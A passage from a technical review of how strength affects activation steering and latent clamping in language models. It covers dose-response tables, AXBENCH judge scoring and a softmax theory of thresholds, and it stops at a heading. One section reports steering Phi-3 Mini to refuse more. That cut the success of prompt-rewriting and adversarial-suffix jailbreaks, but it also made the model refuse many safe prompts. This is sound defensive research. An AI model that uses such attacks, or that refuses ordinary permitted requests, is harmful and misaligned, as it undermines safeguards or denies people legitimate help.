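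They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, using the difference between its average activations on the two languages instead of an autoencoder's latent. With the best fixed strength, the model produced a non-Chinese token in 11.2 per cent of cases. Choosing a strength for each token so that the vector landed in the Chinese basin reduced this only slightly, to 10.6 per cent. When they tried many strengths on each token and kept the best, the rate fell to 4.4 per cent. The best strength therefore varies between tokens even for a single direction, and the basins account for only a small part of the variation. On text from a different source, the basin method did somewhat better, reducing the rate from 8.2 to 6.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the best strength on each token.

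The strength needed also depends on how many token positions are steered. Researchers usually make a model refuse harmless requests by adding a fairly weak vector at every token. Finlayson and colleagues got Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse to explain why the sky is blue by adding a stronger vector at only the first token of its reply. The model then continued the refusal without further steering. A threshold measured at one position therefore cannot be compared directly with one for a clamp applied at every position.

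It is unclear how far this applies to a strongly clamped latent. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder latents and found no plateaus around them. A clamp starts from a real activation, so a weak clamp should stay within the plateau around it and have little effect, but a strong clamp may produce an activation more like the artificial ones.

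### Compensation by later layers

A clamp may also lose some of its effect because later layers undo it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, the vector each layer adds to the residual stream tended to point partly opposite to the one added by the layer before. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, with a low of −0.4. Llama 3 and Gemma show this pattern, but GPT-2 does not. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that this could be why steering requires such extreme amplification.

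Opposition between neighbouring layers is too weak on average to explain why a clamp must be strong before behaviour changes. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of what the first added. Making up for the loss takes an addition 1.25 times as large, and even a similarity of −0.4 would require only 1.67 times. The losses don't accumulate through the model, because layers further apart showed no such opposition.

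But Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer cancels one group of directions almost completely and reinforces a smaller group. If a latent lost 90 per cent of its contribution to this cancellation, a clamp would have to be 10 times as strong to leave the same amount behind. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the latents in Claude were cancelled like this.

Proportional correction cannot create a threshold. It reduces the effect by the same factor at every strength, so a graph of effect against strength would be less steep but would not start flat. GPT-2 has activation plateaus without this form of correction. It also had the highest flip rates in Guo and colleagues' experiment, which fits the idea that correction weakens steering in the other three models. But GPT-2 is by far the smallest of the four, and its answers may simply have been less certain.

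*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a steered model starts writing off topic, then corrects itself and returns to the question. A set of latents linked to self-correction was 4.4 times as active during the off-topic stretch as in answers that stayed on topic throughout. After the correction, these latents were still about twice as active as normal, and the steering kept some of its effect. Steering can therefore be strong enough to change the first sentence of an answer but too weak to change the answer as a whole.

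### Doses for negative clamps

Researchers who want to remove a concept usually start by setting its latent to zero. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found this too weak to make two small Gemma models fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which they wanted to do without harming the models' knowledge of other subjects. They clamped latents only on tokens where they were already active.

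One latent studied closely in the paper, at layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, responds to text about evolution and natural selection. The test question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live close to people, and the latent was active mainly on the text of the correct answer, A. The multiples below are calculated from the latent's maximum activations in the paper, which were 10.88 on the biology questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text.

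| Clamp value | Multiple of the maximum on biology questions | Multiple of the maximum on web text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None visible; A stays above 99% |
| −5 | −0.5 | −1.9 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | −0.9 to −1.4 | −3.8 to −5.8 | Probability starts to shift from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | −1.7 to −1.8 | −6.9 to −7.7 | C rises above 99% |

The threshold is clear, as the clamp had almost no effect up to −5 and had completely changed the answer by −20. Performance on unrelated subjects did not fall until the clamp went beyond −30. The clamp that changed the answer was a little under 2 times the latent's maximum on one set of reference data and about 7 times its maximum on the other. Anthropic's −5 for the code error latent is a multiple of the maximum on general text, so the table's second column of multiples is the closer comparison.

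The result comes from one latent and one question, and even there it varied with the order of the answers. When Farrell and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the four answers, the clamp made the model fail on 19. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24.

It is also unclear whether the clamp removed knowledge about evolution. A control experiment used the original latents to decide where to intervene but pushed along the decoder directions of random latents. This made the method much less effective in gemma-2-2b-it, as expected if the direction matters, but random directions worked just as well in gemma-2b-it, the model in the table. The threshold in gemma-2b-it may therefore partly reflect how large a push in any direction must be to disrupt the answer.

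The companions explanation, applied in reverse, offers one reason why zeroing a latent does so little. Related latents stay active, and they may carry enough of the concept for the model to answer as before. A negative clamp also cancels some of what they contribute. Guo and colleagues' results on Turkish are consistent with this explanation. Zeroing ten latents together moved the probability of the answer twice as far as zeroing one, to 45.7 per cent, but did not change the top-ranked answer.

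Zeroing is sometimes the stronger intervention. Lindsey (2024), cited by Giglemiani and colleagues, compared setting a latent to zero with doubling its activation. Both move the residual stream the same distance, in opposite directions, but zeroing had a significantly larger effect on the model's performance. If a latent is already active, a smaller change may therefore be enough to alter behaviour when lowering its activation than when raising it.

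## The range that gives coherent text about the concept

Only a narrow range of strengths gave coherent text about the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B. Louapre tried coefficients from 0 to about 15 and found that this range lay between roughly 5 and 10, or 1 to 2 times the latent's maximum activation. Even at the best coefficient, more than half of the answers left out the tower, strayed completely from the question or were unreadable. Other researchers have measured how much steering harms performance on unrelated tasks. The strengths that preserve accuracy on those tasks can differ from those that give fluent text.

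### Scoring the text

To locate the useful range, researchers need a score that drops when the concept is missing and also when the text falls apart. Louapre took one from AXBENCH, where Wu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o mini, judge every answer. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities:

- **Concept:** whether the answer clearly includes the latent's subject, regardless of grammar or logic.
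- **Instruction:** whether the answer is on the topic of the user's request.
- **Fluency:** whether the answer reads naturally, regardless of its content.

Wu and colleagues first had the judge give a single overall rating, but it usually didn't penalise a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They needed the fluency score because without it a steered model could score well with incoherent fragments that touch on both the concept and the request. They also had the judge write an explanation before each score, which worked much better than asking for the score alone.

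The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

H = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is zero, H is zero. The overall score for a single answer can therefore only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The table compares the harmonic mean with a plain average for some possible answers.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
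| Good answer that never mentions the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Fluent answer that half keeps to the request and half brings in the concept | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| The concept's name repeated endlessly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Good answer that works the concept in naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second row matches a real example from AXBENCH. Wu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with a latent for positive sentiments and asked it to explain natural selection. The model called natural selection "a resounding success" and credited the enthusiasm of everyone involved.

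A plain average gives this answer the same score as one from an unsteered model, which gets full marks for instruction and fluency. In Louapre's sweep, the best coefficient gave average scores of about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction and 1.0 for fluency, for a plain average of 1.08. The unsteered model's plain average is higher, at close to 1.33, so anyone choosing a coefficient by this measure would choose zero.

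The order of the calculation also affects the overall score. Louapre took the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging and reports an overall score of about 0.45, whereas the harmonic mean of the average scores (0.75, 1.5 and 1.0) is 1.0. Suppose one answer scores 2, 0 and 0 and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both are useless, but their average scores are 1, 1 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1. Taking the harmonic mean for each answer first gives both a score of 0.

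The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.45 means at most 45 per cent of answers scored above zero.

The judge makes mistakes. Louapre used a different model, GPT-OSS, with nearly the same instructions and found that it judged the concept harshly and literally, sometimes not counting a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower. AXBENCH includes an example, from a different steering method, in which a passage about laughter and picnics does not address a question about natural selection. Its listed scores are 0 for positive sentiments and 2 for instruction, the reverse of what one would expect. This may be a printing error, since the example before it has the same three scores.

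Another approach is to set a minimum for coherence and compare concept scores only among the coefficients that meet it. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. As the coefficient rose, the output matched the target better, but its score for fluency and format eventually fell. For five of the seven kinds, the match improved over a range in which fluency stayed high. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also check coherence at every coefficient. Unlike a single best score, a minimum gives the limits of the useful range, though these depend on where the researcher sets it.

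### The Eiffel Tower sweep

Louapre took prompts from Alpaca Eval, a set of about 800 instructions for testing AI assistants. At each coefficient, the model answered 50 of them in up to 256 tokens. The steering was additive and used the single latent at layer 15. The results fall into three regions, and the table converts their boundaries using a residual norm of 15.

| Coefficient | Multiple of the maximum activation | Fraction of the residual norm | Concept score | Instruction and fluency scores |
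|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 1.05 | Below 0.33 | Zero | Close to 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 1.05 to 2.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Rises | Fall abruptly |
| Above 10 | Above 2.1 | Above 0.67 | Falls again | Fall towards zero |

The first region ends almost exactly at the latent's natural maximum of 4.77, so adding the direction at the strength produced by the strongest mention of the tower had no visible effect on unrelated prompts. In the middle region, most of the change came at coefficients of 7 to 9. Above 10, the model increasingly produced strings such as "E E E E E", which repeat the first token of "Eiffel" but don't describe the tower.

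The overall score peaked at a coefficient of 8.5, which is 1.8 times the maximum activation and a little over half the residual norm. Louapre sees this as consistent with the idea that a steering vector should not overwhelm the activations already there.

The sweep locates the useful range better than it locates the best coefficient. With 50 answers at each of two coefficients, and treating the two sets as independent, a difference in average score has to be about 0.39 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 per cent level. When the average is 0.45 and every score is either 0 or at least 1, the standard deviation is at least about 0.5, so the difference would have to be at least about 0.2, nearly half the peak average. The curve is noisy, as Louapre notes, and a coefficient of 8 or 9 might work as well as 8.5.

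Fluency and instruction following tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.80. Both tended to be lower when the concept score was higher, with correlations of −0.37 for fluency and −0.28 for instruction following. These negative correlations probably understate the trade-off between expressing the concept and the other two qualities, because all three scores fall together once the text turns to gibberish.

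### Differences between prompts

At a given coefficient, some prompts gave good answers and others failed completely. Louapre shows this with two prompts on Neuronpedia:

| Prompt | Coefficient of 8 | Coefficient of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model describes itself as a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, apart from a possible leaning towards French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

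The coefficient that worked for one prompt failed for the other, and vice versa. A value between 8 and 11 may work for both, but the useful ranges overlap little, if at all.

A middling average concept score at a coefficient of 8.5 could mean that the model usually mentions the tower awkwardly, or that some prompts are still below their threshold while others have passed it and perhaps gone on to breakdown. The high share of zeros suggests that this mixture of prompts explains much of the average. The output for any one prompt may therefore change more sharply than the averaged curve, which combines changes that happen at different coefficients.

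### The test on 400 prompts

Louapre then tested the coefficient of 8.5 on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The comparison was the unsteered model with a system prompt to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, against 1.67 for the prompted model.

An overall score of 0.44 means that at least 56 per cent of the steered answers scored zero on at least one criterion. Louapre elsewhere reports that about 20 per cent of prompts fail. That figure is too low to describe this test, so it presumably refers to the later versions, which used clamping and different generation settings.

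Fluency was the lowest of the three scores, at about half the prompted model's 1.55. Repetition was a major cause. On average, 27 per cent of the three-token sequences in a steered answer were repeats. The concept score was higher than in the sweep, and the fluency score was lower. The longer limit may explain both changes, since a longer answer gives the model more chances to mention the tower and to start repeating itself. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because the sweep used few prompts.

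### The AXBENCH sweep

Wu and colleagues covered far more latents, with 500 concepts at each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each concept and steering factor, the model answered 10 Alpaca Eval instructions in up to 128 tokens. They used half of the instructions to choose the best factor for each concept and the other half to score it.

The instruction score fell steadily as the factor rose, with every steering method. In the earlier layer of each model, the concept score rose and then fell, as it did for the Eiffel Tower latent. In the later layer, it rose more or less throughout, so the judge still found the concept in answers that no longer addressed the request. For that layer, only the other two scores show the upper limit of the useful range.

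Even with the best factor for each concept, additive steering with latents averaged 0.165 overall, compared with 0.894 for prompting. By the same reasoning as before, at most about 17 per cent of the steered answers scored above zero.

This result does not show that most latents have a narrow useful range, because some may have been scored against the wrong concept. The latents were labelled automatically, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract subjects. The judge will give a latent with the wrong label a zero for concept at every strength. Louapre chose the Eiffel Tower latent by hand, which may be one reason it scored higher, though the models and autoencoders also differ.

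Reporting only the best factor also shows how well steering can work but not how many factors work, so a latent that works at one factor out of 14 could get the same score as one that works at six. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has the same limitation because it follows AXBENCH in taking each latent's best result from a fixed set of strengths. If none of the standard strengths changes the text at all, the researchers also try 15, 20, 30 and 50, so that they don't dismiss a latent only because its threshold is high.

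### Clamping compared with adding

Wu and colleagues also ran their test with clamping, and it did worse than adding at all four places. The win rate in the table is the share of concepts on which clamping beat adding, counting each tie as half a win.

| Model and layer | Score for adding | Score for clamping | Win rate of clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 36.3% |
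| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.061 | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.126 | 42.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.120 | 49.2% |

Louapre found the opposite. Clamping the Eiffel Tower latent at 8.5 made the model refer to the tower more than adding 8.5 did, and the other scores were no worse. Louapre suggests that the disagreement might come from the different models or the choice of concept.

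The gap in AXBENCH is surprisingly large. The two methods do the same thing on most tokens, so their scores should be similar. Clamping could be weaker once the model starts writing about the concept, but choosing the best factor for each concept ought to make up for much of that.

Wu and colleagues report that small clamping factors, like large ones, raised the concept score and lowered the instruction score. They call this trend odd and do not explain it. In Louapre's sweep, by contrast, weak steering had no visible effect. A clamp at 0.4 times the maximum, the lowest factor in AXBENCH, should barely move the residual stream on most tokens.

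One possible cause is the way the clamp subtracts the latent's natural activation. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the encoder's bias and activation function, so what it subtracts is the raw dot product of the encoder vector and the residual stream. Under Anthropic's procedure, the natural activation is exactly zero on most tokens, whereas a raw dot product almost never is. If the experiment followed the printed formula, the displacement on each token would be

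(kM − z) w

where k is the factor, M the maximum activation, z the raw dot product and w the decoder direction. For a small k, the displacement would be close to −z w, which could be large. If z is positive, the displacement would shrink as k rises, reach zero at k = z/M and then grow again, so weak and strong clamps would both disturb the text. This would account for the lower instruction score at small factors, but it is less clear why the concept score would rise. The formula may also be shorthand for the standard procedure, in which case the result remains unexplained.

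An ordinary clamp can lower a latent as well as raise it. Wu and colleagues also tested a clamp that only raises the latent, and its average score was about the same, so lowering the latent is unlikely to be the reason for clamping's poor results.

Louapre suggests that clamping prevents the excessive activations that adding can cause, and that it might also counteract suppressor latents, which other parts of the model may activate to compensate for the steering. Louapre leans towards the second explanation because clamping improved the concept score and left fluency unchanged, but says it needs further investigation.

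An Anthropic-style clamp can never hold the latent higher than adding does, so it is hard to explain an advantage of clamping by suppression. A natural activation is never negative, so adding 8.5 brings the latent's contribution to at least 8.5, while clamping brings it to exactly 8.5. Clamping could still help indirectly if the extreme values it prevents cause the suppression. A clamp that replaces the residual stream's whole component along the latent's direction could help more directly, because it would also erase any opposing contribution from earlier layers.

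AXBENCH is the broader test, with 500 concepts at each layer and a factor chosen separately for each method. Louapre compared the methods on one latent at one coefficient, the one that worked best for adding. If the AXBENCH clamp worked as Anthropic's does, the AXBENCH result should be stronger evidence than Louapre's. The strange effect of weak clamps is a reason to check whether it did before drawing a general conclusion.

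### Accuracy on unrelated tasks

A model can write fluently about a concept and still have lost some of its other abilities. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers steered each latent at nine factors between −20 and 20 and tested the model on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research.

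Accuracy on both tests held up fairly well for factors between −5 and 5, which Anthropic calls the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was much the same for all 29 latents, which surprised the researchers. Its edges are approximate because the researchers tested only nine factors and estimated accuracy from 10 sampled answers to each question.

Anthropic describes the method as adding a constant in the latent's direction, while Wu and colleagues cite the same study as an example of clamping. The study refers to the earlier paper by Templeton and colleagues for details, so its factors are presumably multiples of the maximum activation. At 5 times the maximum, the difference between adding and clamping matters little.

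Steering within this range changed the model's behaviour. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. Steering sometimes also had unexpected effects outside the latent's subject. Steering with a latent for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of gender bias by 10 per cent and a measure of age bias by 13 per cent. A clamp can therefore affect other subjects even when accuracy on general tests is preserved.

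*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives sample answers for the gender bias latent. The model had to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and".

| Factor | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Several possible endings, some with "he" and some with "she" |
| 5 | One ending with "she", then a comment that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field |
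| 12 | A greeting, then remarks about the number of women in elementary teaching, with no completed sentence |

The answer at 12 is mostly readable and is clearly about the latent's subject, gender and work. But it leaves out the nurse and doesn't do the task. On the AXBENCH scale, it would probably score well on concept, poorly on instruction and somewhere in between on fluency.

### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

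In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a less favourable trade-off. They wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They looked for latents that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a petrol bomb, then clamped each one to see which increased refusals most. In preliminary trials, the model's answers mostly began to change at clamp values above 10, so they chose 10 and 12 for the main tests. These are raw values and are not directly comparable with Anthropic's factors.

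The refusal rates below are for Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing.

| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At a clamp value of 10, the model refused many more unsafe prompts, but it also lost 10 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. At 12, its accuracy fell by about half or more. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmarks, so the model was not losing points by refusing the test questions. Running the model on the unclamped reconstruction lowered its MMLU score by only about 2 points and slightly improved GSM8K, so the autoencoder itself does not explain the losses either.

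On MMLU, the steered model picked answer C far more often than any other. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so always choosing C would score about 25 per cent. If defaulting to C caused the whole drop in accuracy, the model would have done so on about 23 per cent of questions at a clamp value of 10 and about 75 per cent at 12.

O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a latent for philosophy also reduced accuracy, in some cases more than amplifying the refusal latent did. The text stayed readable but was often wrong. Asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model credited their creation to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". It treated a request for help with counterfeiting as a discussion of the concept of money. The effect again varied considerably between prompts. With the same latent amplified, the model correctly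 placed the United Nations headquarters in New York without mentioning philosophy.

Several things could explain why Claude 3 Sonnet kept its accuracy and Phi-3 Mini did not. Claude is probably much larger. Anthropic's autoencoder also has about 34 million latents, compared with 24,576 in the one for Phi-3 Mini. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the finer latents of a larger autoencoder might allow more precise steering. Anthropic also measured a different behaviour, shifts in multiple-choice answers, which may appear at lower strengths than full refusals do.

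The same group's other experiments show that the clamping strength needed depends heavily on the behaviour in question. In one kind of attack, another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until Phi-3 Mini complies. Clamping the refusal latent at 6 reduced this attack's success rate only from 91 to 82 per cent, while clamping it at 12 reduced the rate to 10 per cent. A different attack adds a string of characters that stops the model from refusing. Clamping two refusal latents at 4 cut this attack's success rate from 54 to 13 per cent. MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2, so a useful range existed for this purpose with almost no loss in benchmark performance.

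### Why accuracy and fluency give different ranges

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B at seven values, which gives a fuller dose-response curve.

| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 67.6% | 83.3% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
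| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Accuracy fell only modestly up to a clamp value of 2, by which point the model had made about two thirds of its total gain in refusals. Between 2.5 and 3, MMLU fell by 6 points, while GSM8K fell from 61 to 7 per cent. Judged by MMLU alone, the loss at 3 would look moderate, but the model could solve hardly any maths word problems.

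Answer length is one reason for the difference. An MMLU answer is a single letter, chosen immediately after a prompt that the researchers wrote. A GSM8K solution takes many tokens, and each depends on the ones before it, so a single error can ruin the rest. If a solution has ten steps and fails when any one of them does, the scores in the table correspond to a success rate per step of about 98 per cent without steering, 95 per cent at a clamp value of 2.5 and 77 per cent at 3. Compounding greatly magnifies the damage, but the drop from 95 to 77 per cent suggests that performance on individual steps also worsened abruptly between those two clamp values.

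Multiple-choice scores understate the damage, because a model that can no longer write a paragraph may still produce a letter and be right a quarter of the time. A score of 53 per cent is 78 per cent of the original score, but its margin over the 25 per cent expected from random guessing is only about two thirds of the original margin.

The two kinds of test also measure different things. The AXBENCH judge checks whether an answer is on the request's topic, not whether it is true, so the false claim about Alan Turing could get full marks for fluency and instruction. This kind of error makes the useful range look wider on the judge's scores than on a test of accuracy. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge example fits this pattern. Claude wrote coherently about being the bridge at 10 times the maximum, which is well outside the range that preserved accuracy for the 29 latents.

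Accuracy tests do not measure whether the text is about the concept, so an unsteered model and a model with a clamp too weak to have any effect both pass them. Anthropic acknowledges that multiple-choice tests capture only a narrow part of a model's performance and suggests having people compare the steered model's answers in a wider range of situations.

A measure of the target behaviour can mislead in the same way if researchers use it alone. When they clamped a different refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B at 8, the automatic classifier still counted 88 per cent of the answers to unsafe prompts as refusals. But the model scored 1.7 per cent on MMLU, far below random guessing, so it was rarely giving a valid answer.

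## Why the effect rises, peaks and collapses

A language model uses an exponential function to convert its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. As the clamping strength increases, this step alone can produce little change at first, then a range in which several words about the concept compete, and then a collapse onto one of them, much as in the Eiffel Tower sweep. At very large strengths, the model's normalisation layers also contribute. They rescale every vector they receive, so when the vector added by clamping is long enough, the prompt has little influence.

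### An example with three words

The scores are the model's logits. The softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. Suppose that a push of strength s raises each token's logit by s × m, where m is a fixed number for that token. A token with an unsteered probability of p₀ then has a probability of

p(s) = p₀ exp(s m) / Σ p₀ exp(s m)

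where the sum covers all tokens. The formula is exact if a researcher adds the vector right before the matrix that computes the logits. For a push at a middle layer it is an approximation, because the later layers also react to the push.

For example, a model might continue a prompt with "the" 90 per cent of the time, "Paris" 9.9 per cent and "Eiffel" 0.1 per cent. Suppose the direction's m is 0 for "the", 1 for "Paris" and 2 for "Eiffel". The scale of s in this example is arbitrary and unrelated to multiples of a maximum activation.

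| Strength s | "the" | "Paris" | "Eiffel" | "Paris" or "Eiffel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 3% | 97% | 99.99% |

"Eiffel" gains on the other words at every step, but it starts so far behind that it has only 3 per cent at s = 2. If the logits of all other tokens stay the same, a token reaches 50 per cent at

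s = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / m

With an m of 2, a token that starts at a probability of one in a thousand reaches 50 per cent when s is 3.5, and one that starts at one in a million reaches it when s is 6.9. In both cases, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2 units of s. A rarer token therefore shows no visible effect for longer, then rises just as steeply. In practice the effect appears to have a threshold, although the probabilities change smoothly from the start.

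If the model always takes the most probable token, its output switches abruptly from "the" to "Paris" at s = 2.2 and from "Paris" to "Eiffel" at s = 4.6. The useful range in this small example is roughly 2 to 5, where the concept is likely to appear and more than one word for it still has a real chance of being chosen. At s = 8, when sampling, the model would write "Eiffel" 97 times out of 100, whether or not the word fits the sentence.

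"Paris" fades even though the push keeps raising its logit. The rate at which a token's probability changes is

dp/ds = p (m − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains only while its m is above this average. The average starts at 0.1 and climbs as the favoured tokens take over. It reaches 1 at s = 3.4, where "Paris" peaks at 62 per cent, and from then on "Paris" loses more to "Eiffel" than it takes from "the".

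### How divergence grows at small strengths

A common measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the steered model, of the logarithm of a token's steered probability divided by its unsteered one. For vectors added just before the output matrix, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that at small strengths

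KL ≈ ½ s² Var(m)

The variance weights each token by its unsteered probability. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the push, so doubling the push quadruples the divergence.

In the three-word example, the variance is 0.093. At s = 0.1, the formula and the exact calculation both give a divergence of about 0.0005. At s = 2, the formula gives 0.19 but the true value is 0.47, so the formula understates the change by more than half. Above about s = 12, it overstates the change, because the true divergence cannot exceed 6.9, its value when "Eiffel" has all the probability. This is why Entesari and colleagues stress that their approximation is local.

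The length of the vector that clamping adds doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. If the vector raises every logit equally, the logit changes have no variance and the output probabilities stay the same, however long the vector is, but a vector of the same length that raises some likely tokens' logits more than others can change the output a lot. This is another reason two latents can have different effects at the same fraction of the residual norm, and so need different strengths.

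Under the quadratic formula, a plot of divergence against strength starts flat, so it appears to have a threshold even if the model has no activation plateau. A flat start is therefore weak evidence of a plateau by itself. Lee and Heimersheim drew such plots for GPT-2, with pushes up to 101 units long, where two real activations are about 82 units apart on average. Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison is stronger evidence, because the output changed straight away when they started from random vectors, even though these went through the same softmax.

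Real models may also correct errors, which the formula leaves out. A quadratic response can single out at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, but autoencoders find many more latents than that. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an average exponent above the quadratic value of 2 for latents, and found the same in six models with directions taken from pairs of contrasting prompts. They interpret the excess as error correction. Theory predicts error correction in a network that computes with more features than it has dimensions, because the network has to suppress the small interference between features while letting the features themselves through.

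### A theory of steering strength

The three-word example is a special case of a result by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the first theoretical analysis of how strength affects a steered model's output. They study a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens and no token belongs to two concepts. In their example, the concepts are lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another concept.

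In this simple network, each context has its own vector, which training can set freely, and a single matrix turns the vector into logits. There are no attention layers and no normalisation. Training is assumed to have succeeded perfectly, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

The difference-of-means steering vector is the average vector over contexts that show the concept minus the average over contexts that do not. Adding s times this vector changes the probabilities exactly as in the formula above. The value of m for a token is now its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in the others. If a token is consistently 2.7 times as likely in contexts with the concept as in the others, its m is about 1.

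This gives strength a natural unit. If the prompt and all the contrasting contexts come from one opposite concept, such as capitals when the target is lower-case letters, a strength of 1 makes the model predict exactly what it would after a text about the target concept. Larger strengths exaggerate the contrast beyond anything in the data. So the theory explains why the curve bends, but not why a latent often needs more than its natural maximum to have any visible effect.

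Theorem 3.3 shows that as strength increases, each token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest m rise throughout and those with the lowest fall throughout. The proof uses the average m̄, which never decreases because its rate of change is the variance of m. In the simplified model, m is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others, so the other tokens all peak before any concept token does. Over some range of strengths, the other tokens are therefore already becoming less likely while several concept tokens are still becoming more likely. The paper suggests that the sweet spot lies in this range.

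Theorem 3.6 adds up the tokens of a concept. Their total probability is

P(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r − ν(s)))

where r is the logarithm of the concept's odds without steering. The function ν(s) accumulates the gap between the average m inside the concept and the average m outside it. If the gap stayed constant, P would be an exact sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In the three-word example the gap grows from about 1 to about 2 as "Eiffel" displaces "Paris", so the upper half of the S is steeper than the lower half.

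With a suitable ν, this formula can fit any curve between 0 and 1, so it predicts little by itself. The predictions come from the proven properties of ν. For the target concept, ν always rises, so the concept's probability never falls back, and ν cannot rise faster than the difference between the highest and lowest m. A concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest m ends up with a probability of zero under a strong push in either direction. The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.

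Theorem 3.8 concerns cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a set of texts. For small s, steering raises cross-entropy by s²/2 times the variance of m, averaged over contexts. The increase has no term proportional to s because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so a small step in either direction can only increase it. The coefficient of s², half the variance, is the same as in the KL formula because the rise in cross-entropy for such a model is a KL divergence.

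Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows for their model, which is at the exact minimum of its loss, but a real language model is not at that minimum for every kind of text. Steering can also improve performance on individual tasks. For example, O'Brien and colleagues slightly raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics by weakly clamping a refusal latent.

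### Tests on eleven models

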